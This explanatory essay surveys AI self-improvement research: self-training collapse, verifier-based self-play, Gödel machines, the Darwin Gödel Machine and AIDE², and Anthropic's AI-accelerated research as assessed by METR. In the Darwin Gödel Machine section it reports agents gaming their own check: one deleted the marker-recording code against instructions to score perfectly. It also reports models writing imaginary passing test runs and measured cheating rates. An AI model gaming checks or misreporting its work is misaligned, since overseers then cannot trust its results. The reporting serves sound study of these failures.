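| Source of the extra bits | Accuracy on 64 later bits | Hidden rule recovered | Average rounds to recovery |
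|---|---|---|---|
| The program's own best rule | 0.538 | 2.1% | 14.69 |
| The true rule, at random positions | 0.990 | 87.5% | 7.25 |
| The true rule, at chosen positions | 1.000 | 100% | 5.04 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. Runs that never recovered the rule are counted as 15 rounds in the averages. In all three versions, the program's best rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so this agreement could not show which version was improving.

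The closed loop's failure follows almost entirely from its design. A bit generated by the leading rule cannot contradict that rule, so the program could have run for a thousand rounds without switching to a different one. By the data-processing inequality, its own bits contained no new information about the hidden rule. The experiment is useful as a demonstration, but its result was predictable.

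Choosing the checks instead of making them at random reduced the number needed by about 30%. If the rules divided evenly, eight bits would leave about 44 of the 11,250. Singling one out by halving the remaining candidates each time would take five or six more bits, which is close to the 5.04 rounds the program took. The saving supports the claim in *Think Twice* that a better thinker needs fewer observations, though the program's list always included the true rule, whereas a scientist can't be sure that the true hypothesis is among those being considered.

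### How little correction is enough

One might expect a model to need a fixed minimum of outside data in every round, say 5%. Zenil and colleagues show that it doesn't. Suppose a share aₜ of round t's material comes from a correct outside source P, and the rest from the current model Qₜ. Then

Qₜ₊₁ = aₜP + (1 − aₜ)Qₜ,

and subtracting P from both sides gives

Qₜ₊₁ − P = (1 − aₜ)(Qₜ − P).

Each round multiplies the error by 1 − aₜ. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the fraction of the error left after n rounds is

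1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

After 99 rounds only 1% of the original error remains, even though the outside share has itself fallen to 1%. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the fraction left is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = (n + 2) / (2(n + 1)).

After 99 rounds, 50.5% of the original error remains, and it never falls below half. The error would shrink towards zero if the shares added up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does, but here they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and their sum never passes 0.65.

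Real training uses limited samples, which add errors of their own. To be sure of overcoming these errors too, the number of outside examples should keep rising, even while their share falls. For example, rounds of 4, 9 and 16 examples could include 2, 3 and 4 from outside, with the model producing the rest.

"Error" here means distance from the outside source. If that source is human writing, the model learns to write like people, including their mistakes. To do better than its source, a model needs something that rejects a wrong answer even when most of the training text contains it. A proof checker can do this, but its effect can't be expressed as a share of the training data.

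### Puzzles that a computer can mark

Running code is another way to reject wrong answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models set themselves programming puzzles and solve them, with no human-written questions or answers.

Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the output. For example, the program might add up the digits of a number, with input 347 and output 14. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, or find an input that gives 14, in which case 59 is also correct. It may also see several inputs and outputs, with a short description, and have to write a program that works on pairs it hasn't seen.

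A code executor, which is software that runs Python, checks the model's work. It rejects any proposed program that crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different results when run twice. For the rest, it computes the true output and marks the model's answers against it. Running a program reveals errors in the model's reasoning without adding any facts about the outside world.

The model also earns a reward for setting good puzzles. A puzzle it always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − s, where s is the fraction of its attempts that succeed. One success in eight attempts earns 7/8, and seven successes earn 1/8.

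The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Starting from that example, a coding model with 7 billion parameters raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best similar model trained on human-made problems. Larger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion.

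The name "Absolute Zero" is misleading in one respect, because these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, whereas AlphaZero started from random numbers. Most of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain was in mathematics, where its score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though it had practised only on code. It probably didn't learn that much mathematics from Python puzzles, so some of the gain must have come from using what it already knew. A Llama model of similar size, which was weaker to begin with, gained only 3.2 points.

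In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested what the executor contributes by removing parts of it. Their model predicted about 14% of program outputs correctly at the start and 71% after training with the full executor. They then rewarded the model for agreeing with its own other attempts instead of using the executor's answers, but kept the filter that rejects programs with no definite output. The model still reached 67%. When they removed the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under every reward they tried, including one based on the true answers.

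Checking the questions therefore mattered more than marking the answers. Without the filter, the model generated puzzles whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stored a set, and it learned little even from the true answers. The model rewarded for agreement ended up giving almost perfectly consistent answers, nearly all of them wrong. Letting in just 5% of the faulty puzzles opened a wide gap between agreement and accuracy during training.

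### Where the gains stop

In long runs, Absolute Zero's reward for setting puzzles can lead the model to set long, messy ones. The reward is highest for puzzles the model can barely solve, and length and messiness alone can make a puzzle hard. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, saw this happen with theorems. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 mathematical statements to prove. One copy of the model invented easier, related statements, another tried to prove these and the originals, and Lean checked the proofs. When the first copy's reward depended only on difficulty, more than 80% of its statements eventually ended in a messy series of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements.

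To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues had a third copy of the model score each invented statement for relevance and clarity. With this scoring, the small model proved more of the 3,323 target statements than a related model with 671 billion parameters had proved in four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model, which by then had produced 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 per target statement. Its progress was also slowing, and the curve the researchers fitted to it levels off at about 67% of the target statements.

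The targets were essential. When the researchers didn't show the inventor which statements remained unproved, its problems were hard enough, but training on them worked no better than ordinary training on the targets. Lean could check whether a proof was valid, but people had chosen which statements were worth proving.

Chen and Li (2026) give a more hopeful theoretical result in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*. They show that a prover and an inventor of theorems can together make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially if theorems are well connected, meaning that steps between related theorems lead to most of the others. We don't know whether the theorems people care about are connected in this way, and the levelling off at 67% is not encouraging.

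### When the model marks its own work

Most questions people ask have answers that can't be checked by running code or using a proof checker. A common substitute is majority voting, in which a model answers the same question many times and training treats the most frequent answer as correct. Other methods reward the model for being confident. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) find in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all such methods make the model more likely to give the answers it already favours.

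Suppose a model faces ten questions. On six of them it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other four it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. On average it gets 4.8 right. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its score rises to six. But anyone could have got six right from the old model by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer. On each of the four harder questions, the old model had a 94% chance of being right at least once in eight tries, while the new one is always wrong.

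This is consistent with the argument about copying, because a model that learns from its majority answers is not copying its own distribution. It learns to produce in one attempt the answers it previously needed many attempts to find. AlphaZero's network learned from its search in a similar way, but the rules of the game corrected that search, whereas a majority vote has no such correction.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measured both the gain and the loss from R-Zero, a system that writes its own questions and marks them by majority vote. In their comparison, R-Zero raised a small model's average over ten tests from 36.3 to 43.2, slightly above Absolute Zero's 41.4, so voting can work well for a while. They also ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested it on mathematics problems it had not trained on.

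| Round | Right on one try | Right at least once in eight | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

Absolute Zero's performance also rose, levelled off and declined over 15 rounds. An executor can keep marking answers accurately after the model has stopped learning from the puzzles. Wang and colleagues stopped training their own improved version early and then added outside problems that resembled the model's failures, and its mathematics average rose by another 2.1 points.

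Most of the damage seems to come from questions on which the majority answer is wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), training stayed stable once the researchers removed those questions, but they needed the true answers to identify them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports lasting gains from majority voting only in models that already specialised in mathematics. Rewards for confidence led to collapse in every setting tested. Training set size also matters. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more consistently went wrong.

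Self-criticism can work better when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with factoring 8,051. Early evidence from He and colleagues indicates that training on such checks keeps improving a model without the usual collapse. Bailey's group also used a model to score theorems that a model had invented. This scoring raised the fitted ceiling from 65.5% to 67.1%, a small gain given the fit's uncertainty of about 1.1 points, and Lean still checked every proof. Self-criticism doesn't help with facts such as the capital of Australia, because a model that has learned the wrong answer, Sydney, will also approve it.

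### How much this says about language models

Zenil and colleagues claim in their paper's subtitle that self-improvement and the Singularity are not near "without symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building explicit programs, equations or other models and testing what follows from them. They add that a neural network doing this would count, and that the developers of Fable and Astra already use such methods. Claude writing a proof and submitting it to Lean also seems to qualify. The claim is therefore about a kind of system that the leading companies are not relying on, and it gives little reason to think self-improvement is far away.

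Their evidence about real language models comes from a different test. They asked 26 models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, to predict sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2, and compared them with a simple method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A Solomonoff-style ideal reasoner that gave this method a tenth of its starting weight could never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind on its worst sequence, and the median model was 36.5 bits behind.

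The limit of 3.32 bits depends on giving the simple method a weight of one tenth. On longer sequences, three of the models settled at a steady distance of roughly 7 to 13 bits, as an ideal reasoner would if it gave that method less weight. Some other measurements changed a great deal when the researchers put a space after each digit. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and also that the test covers only bare models predicting digits. A model that predicts digits badly might still write a short program that fits the sequence and run it to get the next digit.

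Their most important point doesn't depend on the digits. Chess has a fixed test of success, but a system supposed to improve at everything will sometimes have to change its tests. If it can choose tests it already passes, its scores will rise whether or not it is getting better.

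## Programs that rewrite their own code: from proof to trial

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers inside its network. A program can also improve itself by editing its own source code. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it had proved that the rewrite was worthwhile.

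### A proof before every change

A Gödel machine starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world, perhaps by steering a robot, and may do it badly. The other searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the rewards it can earn, and whatever its designers assume about the environment. The search tries out new pieces of code together with attempted proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

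expected reward from switching to the new code now > expected reward from continuing to search.

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof search.

The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding something better later, so a proof that switching now is better also shows that waiting isn't worth it. The expected reward covers the rest of the machine's life, so the proof must also account for any later rewrites the new code would make. Schmidhuber's design therefore doesn't need a second machine to supervise how the first one changes its method of rewriting itself.

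The machine never has to try a rewrite out. It can accept observations as facts, and it may run a program to learn its output, but it decides whether to make the change by deduction alone. Whether a rewrite is better becomes a logical question, and the answer depends on the axioms. If the designers assumed that floors are always dry, the machine might correctly prove from that assumption that a faster gait earns the robot more reward, but the robot could then fall on a wet floor.

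Such proofs are very hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine will never find proofs for some good rewrites, however long it searches. The search is also slow, because it gives each method of building proofs a share of the time equal to that method's starting probability. If there are 50 possible instructions, a particular method ten instructions long has a probability of 1 in 50¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷, and finding it takes about 10¹⁷ times as long as running it. If the method takes a thousand steps to run, a computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 3,000 years to find it. The machine could speed up its own search, but only after finding a first proof.

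The biggest obstacle is that nobody can write the axioms for most interesting changes. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI that writes code. A seemingly useful tool designed for one setup may confuse the AI in another, and its effect depends on how the AI's language model was trained. There is no theory from which to deduce whether the tool would help.

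### A benchmark in place of a proof

Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement for proof and tested each rewrite instead. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the program that runs it. The program contains the model's instructions, its tools for reading and editing files, and its rules for when to try again. The agents can edit this program but not the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round has four steps.

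1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

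An agent that solves a fraction *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

in the choice of parent. An agent that solves 50% and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent. This gives unpromising agents a chance. In the main run, the line of descent that led to the best agent twice passed through one that scored worse than its parent.

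After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. The best checked open-source agent that people had built around the same model solved 51.0% of them. Many of the discoveries were mundane. The first agent could change a file only by rewriting all of it, and a descendant gained a tool for replacing a single passage. Another change made the agent try again if it had altered only test files. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

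The researchers also ran versions with parts removed, and repeated the comparison on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

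When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, nearly two thirds of the full system's 30-point gain. That much of the gain therefore didn't require the agent making the edits to improve. The other 11 points are the evidence for recursion. The evolving agents also produced working offspring more often, 51% of the time against 33%. But the full system's 50.0% score comes from a single run, and that system cost more than twice as much to run as the control, so luck or heavier spending may account for some of the difference. Luck is a less likely explanation on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

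In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which in long sessions sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run, with every test passing, instead of running the tests. They had the agent's code record a special marker whenever it actually used a tool. A hidden scoring program searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they would indicate a faked run. One agent cheated by deleting the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, and got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rewrites. Another reached 1.67 without cheating. Cheating was more common when the researchers left the scoring program visible. In the main run, o1 could see the benchmark's private tests, but the researchers inspected the rewrites and found no sign that any agent had copied answers from them.

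### A better-controlled successor

The most convincing successor is AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In an eight-day run, it searched for better AI research agents, which are programs that improve other programs, for example by training a more accurate model. Every version had the same dollar budget for each task, so none could win by spending more. Each version's grade came from data it never saw.

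The system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The best agent the system found also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject not covered by the tasks used for selection. On a separate set of tasks, the cheating rate fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites.

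In the main run, the accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. This is unsurprising, because the engineers' agent proposed all of them and stayed the same while it improved other agents. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the Gemini 3 Flash used by the agents it rewrote.

Other successors have higher reported SWE-bench scores, but these are hard to compare. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the system starts by solving 41 of 60 tasks (68.3%) and reaches 47 (78.3%), while a competing method, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reaches 44 (73.3%), three fewer. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Huxley machine's developers had earlier reported 56.7% with a different model. The change of model probably accounts for most of the 17-point difference between the Huxley machine's two scores.

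### Why no check can be perfect

A self-improving system needs a check that decides which rewrites to keep. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic check that always finishes can be right about every rewrite, however long it is allowed to run. In the proof, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program prints 0.

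1. Assume there is a check that always finishes, accepts every real improvement and rejects everything else.
2. Write a new program that contains the check and runs it on the new program's own code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.
3. Have the new program print 0 if the check accepts it, and 1 if the check rejects it.
4. If the check accepts, the new program is no better than the old one. If the check rejects, it has turned down a real improvement. Either way it is wrong, so no such check exists.

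Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can decide about other programs. They also show that an easier task is impossible. In this task, a search procedure gets a list of proposals and only has to find one improvement if the list contains any. Suppose the first proposal is a program that prints 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and the rest are copies of the current program. If the procedure picks the first proposal, that program prints 0 and is no improvement; if it doesn't, the program prints 1 and the procedure has missed the only improvement on the list.

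Adding randomness to the check doesn't help. If a check flipped coins and was right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal, a slower check could work through every possible sequence of flips, take the majority answer and always be right, which is impossible. Keeping the check secret makes the trick program harder to write, but the check's decisions gradually reveal how it works. The theorem doesn't cover a check that consults a person.

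A guarantee is possible again if each program has a time limit and the number of proposals is capped. The check can then run every proposal and compare the scores. The trick program has to run the whole check inside itself, which takes longer than the time limit, so it scores 0. Real benchmarks already have such limits, so the theorem is no obstacle to systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine.

However, the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, but too slowly to finish any in time, so it scores 0. Each rewrite makes it fast at one task and unable to do another. After five rewrites, all of which passed the check, its score has risen to 5, but it can solve only five of the ten tasks at any speed. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

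If its axioms are true, a Gödel machine never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. A computer can list all the proofs that follow from a set of axioms, but it can't list all the real improvements, because that would require listing all the old programs that run forever without printing 1, which no procedure can do. So some real improvements have no proof. There must be infinitely many of them, because a finite number could be added to the list by hand.

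### Improving a mind one part at a time

Kruel doubted that a mind could cope with its own complexity, but the Darwin Gödel Machine had to cope with only part of its own. The agent that added the tool for replacing a passage had to understand one file of ordinary code. It didn't need to understand how the weights of Claude 3.5 Sonnet produce a program, and nobody understands that in detail.

Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be generally easier to justify than total ones. He points out that making one subroutine of the proof search twice as fast is plainly worth the moment it takes to install, and that proving this doesn't require calculating how much reward the machine will earn over the rest of its life.

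The effects of changing a program are hard to predict because its parts interact. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code, although each came from a change that had looked like an improvement. AIDE² rejected 92 of its 99 proposals. Both systems selected changes by testing them rather than by understanding them, as evolution does.

None of these systems rewrote its language model, which may matter more than the rest of the agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, 80 rounds of self-editing raised the agent's score from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini as the model. The original agent, without any self-editing, scored 32.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench, the agent's code mattered more. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19.0% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues write that agents could in principle rewrite the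 scripts that train their models, but they left this out because training takes so much computing power.

### Did the improver get better?

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use "improver" to mean the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies changes. They note that a series of better agents doesn't show that the improver is getting better. A fixed procedure can also produce such a series, as AIDE² did.

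Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, use a robot arm that keeps missing the same grasp to distinguish recursive self-improvement from simpler kinds of improvement. If practice fixes the grasp, the robot's behavior has improved. If the robot also gets better at choosing which attempts to practice, its way of learning has improved. Neither is recursive unless what the system learned from earlier repairs makes its next repair better, and the improved repair process then helps produce its own next improvement.

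Showing that a new improver is better than the old one takes a controlled comparison. Both should get the same starting agent, tasks and number of attempts, and the new one should produce the better agent. To test whether the gain leads to further gains, each improver should then revise itself once more before a second comparison. Luo and colleagues propose a two-round experiment for robots. None of the robot studies they reviewed had isolated a gain due to recursion, and each trial on a real robot takes time and wears down the machine.

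*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes closest to such a test in software. In the original system, a fixed procedure that people wrote for coding tasks determined what each agent should work on. In the new one, the agents can rewrite that procedure as well. The researchers let the system evolve on two tasks: predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the evolved improver and gave it 50 attempts to produce an agent for the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

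| System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Evolving improver against the original, on coding | 50.0% against 39.0% |
| Hyperagents | Evolved improver against the original, on a new task | A large gain against almost none |
| AIDE² | Discovered agent as improver against the engineers' agent | No clear difference |

The result in *Hyperagents* is the best evidence so far that an improver can itself improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine's own improvers gained almost nothing on the same task, even after people had adapted them to the two earlier tasks. However, the starting agent scored zero at grading only because its answers were in the wrong format, and the first agent for judging papers had failed in the same way. Some of what carried over may have been skill at fixing formats. Zhang and colleagues also report that gains kept building when the evolved system went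 on improving itself in a new setting, but they say this doesn't yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The AIDE² comparison was inconclusive because the results were too noisy and more runs were too expensive.

Such tests are rare. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (July 2026), Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improvement and found that nearly all were about systems that improve against a fixed outside test. They found few systems in any category that run without any human review. They reserve the term "open-ended" for self-improvement in systems that have no fixed outside test and can change the criteria or machinery of improvement. Even the hyperagents fall short of that standard, because people fixed how to score them.

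Chen and colleagues treat verification as the limit on every method they cover, because each depends on a reliable signal of what counts as better. They rank checks by strength, from proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that reported self-improvement is stronger where the check is stronger. The survey samples very recent work, with 74% of the papers from 2026, and it can't include what AI companies don't publish.

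Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, which covers 55 automatic improvement loops in 22 fields and sorts the fields into five levels by how hard it is to check the work. In 53 of the 55 loops, a computer could check results by running tests, simulating the outcome or reproducing a published result. The other two were in robotics and law. Models answer exam questions in economics, history and philosophy about as well as in many fields that have such loops, but checking real work in these three subjects takes an expert's judgement. Researchers may also prefer fields where experiments are cheap, so loops may be possible in fields where the count found none.

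Chen and colleagues add that people still choose what deserves testing in the first place, which their ranking of checks doesn't address.

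## AI research done by AI at Anthropic and OpenAI

The self-editing programs left their language models unchanged because training a new one costs too much. Anthropic and OpenAI do train new models, and their existing models now do much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude works with people, whereas Good's machine would design its successors alone, but the two cases are similar enough that Claude's work can show which parts of the job still need an experiment.

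### How a company makes a new model

The work goes through roughly five steps, and each has its own way of showing the researchers that they are wrong.

| Step | What happens | What can expose a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Somebody proposes a change, such as a new training method or mix of data | Calculation and earlier results |
| Small experiment | Researchers train one small model with the change and one without | Scores on material neither model has seen |
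| Larger experiment | They repeat the comparison with bigger models | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Training run | They combine the winning changes in one very large model | Crashes, bugs, or slower learning than they forecast |
| Evaluation | They test the finished model and release it | Benchmarks, outside testers and users |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar chain and points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop.

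Nearly all of this feedback comes from computers, and only the users at the end bring in facts about the wider world. It is a logical question whether a training method lowers a model's error on a fixed set of questions, but nobody can answer it without running the program. AI researchers therefore wait for chips to run their experiments rather than for cells to grow, as Kelly's biologists do. The wait gets longer and more expensive with each step of the table. Most of the published evidence about AI doing research comes from the small experiments, where feedback is quick and cheap.

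### Faster code and a safety problem

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

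Anthropic warns that the figure of 52 does not measure a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Code that experts have tuned for years leaves much less. The human figure covers at most one working day, and the same person might get much further in a month. But every model faced the same task, so the rise from 3 to 52 is a real gain on a problem where timing the code and running a set of tests catches every mistake.

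A project from April 2026 was closer to ordinary research. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly, and the strong one reaches 80% after training on correct answers. If researchers instead train the strong model using only the weak one's supervision and it reaches 70%, they have recovered half of the gap.

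Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week, which in this example would mean a score of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would mean a score of 79.4%. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. The agents' computing cost $18,000, or only about $22 an hour.

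People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. More importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

Whether the method would transfer to large models was a known unknown, since anyone on the project could have asked, and a further experiment settled it. The reason it failed to transfer is a better candidate for an unknown unknown. Some difference between the small and large models mattered, and the agents could have spent another 800 hours trying to improve their score on the small ones without discovering it. The extra work might even have made transfer worse, because a long search for a high score also finds tricks that work only on the models being tested. Pfizer was in a similar position with torcetrapib, which raised HDL substantially.

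A careful researcher might have exposed the trouble without a full-size model, by trying the method on small models of several sizes and checking whether the gain shrank as the models grew. That is still an experiment, but it takes little compute, and a better thinker would be more likely to run it early.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers call this kind of judgement research taste, and Anthropic has tried to measure it. The company picked 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 when a researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of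 the time.

As a check, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of the time when the researcher has chosen poorly and 20% of the time otherwise would win more than half the time overall only if researchers chose poorly at more than about two thirds of such moments (0.68 × 64 + 0.32 × 20 ≈ 50). Anthropic's researchers presumably choose poorly less often than that.

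The design probably exaggerates the contrast, though. The judge knew how the person's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have. Almost any other suggestion could look better than a choice that had failed, and a suggestion that would have worked just as well could look worse than a choice that had succeeded. So 64% is probably too high and 20% too low. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same moments, but it amounts to about 17 moments, only a little more than chance would usually produce.

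Anthropic argues that taste may matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that kind of work. If this is right, Kruel's first premise, that large gains in intelligence depend on undiscovered ideas, is too strong. But seeing what breaks is itself a way of finding unknown unknowns by experiment, since engineers have to run the model to discover faults they didn't foresee.

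### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A model can do very well on set tasks without its maker producing better models any sooner. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the most serious attempt to measure the pace of model improvement. A team with the combined hours of two and a half full-time employees spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. It interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal figures on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

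Outsiders can see only part of the evidence, an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes roughly two years of its earlier progress in one year. The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it covers only the error in each model's score, and that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

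When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests the estimates may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace of progress was otherwise unchanged. Released models alone could suggest that it was. METR is more cautious and says the unreleased models' scores make a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. Even a lasting change would fall short of an intelligence explosion, in which the pace would keep rising. If the pace doubles once and stays there, each year brings two years of progress at the old rate.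 A single year at a higher pace can't show whether the pace will keep rising.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Another said AI may have helped by making experiments faster to code. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now they try far more of them. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

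*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the conclusion that matters most for Kelly's argument, but outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that this information could help other developers go faster. METR staff saw the evidence and took no payment from Anthropic, so their judgement carries some weight. But they could check only for bottlenecks that somebody had thought of. The researchers whose method failed on larger models could also have reported no obvious bottleneck the week before they tried it.

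### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

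In early November Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds little to METR's evidence about how fast the company was already moving.

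### Twelve times faster at a desk

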